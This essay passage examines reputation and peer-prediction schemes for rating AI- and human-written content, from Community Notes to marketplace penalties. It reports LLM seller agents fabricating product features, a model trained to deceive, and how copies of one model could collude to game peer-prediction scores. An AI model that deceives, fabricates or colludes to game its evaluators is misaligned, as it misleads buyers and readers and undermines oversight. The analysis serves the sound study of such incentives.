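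By September 2026, the number of helpful notes per day had risen 86%, although a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the rise was due to AI. X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. It therefore had nearly four times as many notes shown per rating as all other writers combined. This matters because raters' time is scarce. Among undecided notes, 54% had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for a note to be shown. Miller and colleagues work for the company that runs the system, so they have an interest in its success.

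*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) reports more mixed results for a different AI writer. Raters found 13% of its notes helpful and 1% unhelpful, compared with 18% and 4% of human notes. Its successful notes took a median of 7.4 hours to be rated helpful, compared with 5.9 hours for human notes. The AI submitted its notes later, so fewer people rated them, which probably lowered its success rate. It still did better than about 85% of individual human writers. This can be true despite its lower success rate if a small number of skilled people write a large share of the human notes.

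*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed the rule X follows, that both people and AI can write notes but only people can rate them. This keeps one model's mistakes from counting as many independent votes. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, because X trains parts of its AI writer on past ratings, and the writer may learn what persuades raters as well as what is true. The 97% figure comes from notes that people wrote before AI writers arrived, so researchers would need to repeat that study with AI-written notes.

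A newer feature makes the division less clear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes how X's Grok model has drafted some notes since February 2026 and revised them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. Contributors who have helped shape a note may judge it less independently.

Community Notes reduces errors caused by factional bias. It also publishes a single verdict for everyone, which increases agreement. But it can't correct a mistake that both sides share.

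### Comparing one report with another

None of these schemes gives a rater much reason to look closely before voting. Rewarding raters for agreeing with each other would give anyone with an unusual experience a reason to hide it. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposes peer prediction instead. The site uses one rater's report to forecast what a second rater will say, then scores the first rater on how accurate the forecast was.

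Their example applies to two people who test a programming answer. Half of all answers are sound. A tester finds that a sound answer works 85% of the time and a flawed one 45% of the time, perhaps because the flaw appears only in some cases. Suppose Alice's test fails. The answer is now more likely to be flawed, but Bob's test still has a 54% chance of succeeding. If the site rewarded Alice for agreeing with Bob, she would do better to falsely report a success.

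Under peer prediction, the site uses her report to forecast Bob's. It predicts a 71% chance that Bob will report a success if she reports one, and a 54% chance if she reports a failure. Her score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to Bob's actual report. The table shows her average score if Bob is honest.

| Alice's test | Score if she reports success | Score if she reports failure |
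|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Fails | −0.75 | −0.69 |

Honest reporting scores higher in both rows. The gap is small, but the site can widen it by multiplying all scores by the same number. Multiplying by 50 would give Alice an advantage of about 3 points for reporting a failure honestly, enough to outweigh a bribe worth 2 points. She also needs a reason to run the test. Testing and reporting honestly gives her an average score of −0.632, while always reporting success without testing gives her −0.656. If a test takes effort worth 1 point, the site has to multiply the scores by at least 42 to make testing worthwhile.

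Peer prediction therefore penalizes lies and careless reports, which the standard reputation models don't do, and it doesn't require anyone to know whether the answer is sound. But the calculation assumes that Bob is honest too. If he always reports success, Alice scores −0.34 for reporting success and −0.62 for reporting failure, so she should ignore her test and always report success. Always reporting failure is also an equilibrium, since she would score −0.78 for matching Bob and −1.24 for reporting success.

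Loiseau's notes describe these uninformative equilibria as less likely than honesty, which may be true of strangers who can't communicate. But always reporting success gives each rater a higher score than honest testing does (−0.34 instead of −0.63) and takes no effort, so raters who can talk to each other, or AI agents that learn from their scores, have a good reason to choose it.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) address this problem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with a version that rewards a report only for improving the forecast over what the forecaster would have predicted without it. Once the forecaster has learned that everyone always reports success, another such report does not improve the forecast, so it earns nothing. The paper proves that if everyone starts from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honest reporting is an equilibrium and nobody earns more in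 any other equilibrium. If beliefs differ, a large and varied pool of participants and forecasters can compensate.

Qiu and colleagues applied the method to language models, with a second model as forecaster. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then retrained it using peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the forecaster was about 60 times smaller. When they asked a language model to judge answers directly, it did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. A community might therefore be able to use a small, inexpensive model to help evaluate much stronger ones.

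However, copies of one AI model can break both versions of the method. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser assume that raters' impressions are independent of each other once the quality of the answer is fixed. Copies of a model are likely to misread the same answer in the same way, and will then confirm each other's mistakes.

Copies could even score well without evaluating the answer. Suppose Alice and Bob are copies that report success whenever an answer is longer than average, which is true half the time. Their reports always match. Under the original scoring, they earn an average of −0.56, compared with −0.63 for honest, independent testers. Under the version that rewards improved forecasts, honest testers earn only about 0.015 per report because their tests are noisy, while the copies earn 0.69 because each one's report predicts the other's perfectly.

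The copies don't have to plan this, since training them on their scores could be enough to produce it. A site can reduce the risk by comparing AI reviewers only with people or with different models. But different models also share many mistakes, so the site would still need to test some answers directly.

### How often to check

The required number of checks depends on what a liar gains and loses. If a lie gains g, the chance of a check is p, and a liar who is caught loses F, lying is a bad bet when

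p × F > g.

If posting an unchecked chatbot answer saves an hour and a good reputation is worth three hours of work, the site has to check more than one answer in three to deter such posts.

Because checks can be wrong, the condition becomes p(d − e)F > g, where d is the probability that a check catches a fake and e is the probability that it wrongly condemns honest work. With d at 80% and e at 5%, the site in the example has to check more than 44% of answers. Raising the penalty to 20 hours lowers this to about 7%. At either break-even point, an honest contributor loses an average of four minutes per answer to wrongful penalties. However, the three-hour penalty falls on one honest answer in 45, while the 20-hour penalty falls on one in 300. A site that relies on rare checks and harsh penalties therefore needs a good appeals process.

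AI also makes lies harder to deter by increasing the number of submissions. A team that can check 50 submissions a week covers 10% of 500 but only 1% of 5,000, so the penalty would have to be ten times as large to deter the same lie. That is impossible when offenders can replace their accounts. Limiting submissions may therefore do more than toughening penalties.

### Penalties based on complaints

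Some platforms can't check claims and have to rely on complaints. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a marketplace in which language-model agents wrote product listings for competing sellers. They used real catalogs from 3,350 brands and counted a claim as fabricated if the product's full record didn't support it. Under competitive pressure, the four models tested fabricated 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when told to be honest.

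The platform in the simulation never sees the true record. It knows only what share of buyers complain, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake. Yang and colleagues propose a penalty called CARP, which lowers a seller's reputation, measured from 0 to 1, by

k × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 7.5%).

Here k sets the severity of the penalty. Sellers with a complaint rate below 7.5% are not penalized, so an honest seller with a rate of 5% loses nothing. If 20% of buyers complain, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 0.575k, while one with a reputation of 0.5 loses 0.35k. The penalty rises with reputation because buyers are assumed to scrutinize trusted sellers less, so each lie by a trusted seller leads to fewer complaints.

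Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under the beta reputation system and two other standard methods, 91% under a fixed penalty, and 89% under CARP without the 7.5% allowance. With all four models, CARP also did best on a combined measure of harm to buyers and honest sellers. It thus discourages lying while protecting honest sellers from errors.

The penalty alone hardly changed what the agents wrote. It protected buyers mainly by reducing the sales of sellers who lied. Fabrication fell only when Yang and colleagues added SPARC, a short note that appears after an agent's score drops. The note reminds the agent to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider any behavior that may have hurt them. In a version where agents remembered the lesson, fabrication fell by 57 percentage points for Gemma 3 27B and 62 for Llama 3.3 70B, the two open models, and by 17 for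 GPT-4.1 mini and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A neutral note at the same moments had almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the agents became honest out of self-interest. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because they never tested the occasional note without a penalty for lying. They also report that when the note appeared in every round, agents became honest even without a penalty, so the note may work partly as an instruction. In a real marketplace, sellers who profit from lies would have little reason to install it.

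A seller could also try to lie only as much as the allowance permits. Agents told to do this lied too much, fabricating 47% to 77% of the features they added, and were heavily penalized. A seller that calculated perfectly would do better, but would mislead only about 2% of buyers under normal conditions and 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common.

The study leaves out sellers who work together and false complaints by rivals. If 5% of genuine buyers complain by mistake, three fake buyers for every hundred real ones would push an honest seller over the limit, and the seller with the best reputation would lose the most. The method also works only if people notice they were misled, which readers of a wrong answer may never do.

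### Separate records for separate skills

A single score can also mislead by combining different kinds of work. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a system for software marketplaces that keeps a separate "reputation card" for each type of task. It has three layers:

- In the functional layer, agents do the work and verifiers check it.
- In the reputation layer, software collects the results, updates the cards and decides which agents may take which jobs.
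- In the storage layer, a blockchain holds proofs of the records so that no single operator can quietly change or delete them.

Each result records how rigorously it was checked. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, based on automated tests, plus ten security audits that only automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits, which experts reviewed by hand, with an 85% success rate. A single average would favor the first agent, but the system would choose the second for a security audit of software that handles $10 million.

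This should lower the error rate by ignoring irrelevant successes and giving less weight to superficial checks. But Chishti and colleagues have not tested the system, and their example is only illustrative. They rank types of checks by strength but don't say how many automated tests equal one expert review, so a score can't be calculated from the published design. They also leave open how new agents should get started. They note that agents and verifiers could collude, and suggest assigning verifiers at random to counter this.

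The design deters lying by requiring agents to deposit collateral, which they can lose for poor work. This helps with disposable accounts, because abandoning the account means losing the money. But the deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the possible gain. If an agent could steal the full $10 million and had a 90% chance of being caught afterwards, the deposit would have to exceed $11.1 million, which few honest agents could afford. If a check caught 90% of attacks before the software went live, it would prevent those thefts as well as trigger the penalty, so a deposit of just over $1.1 million would be enough.
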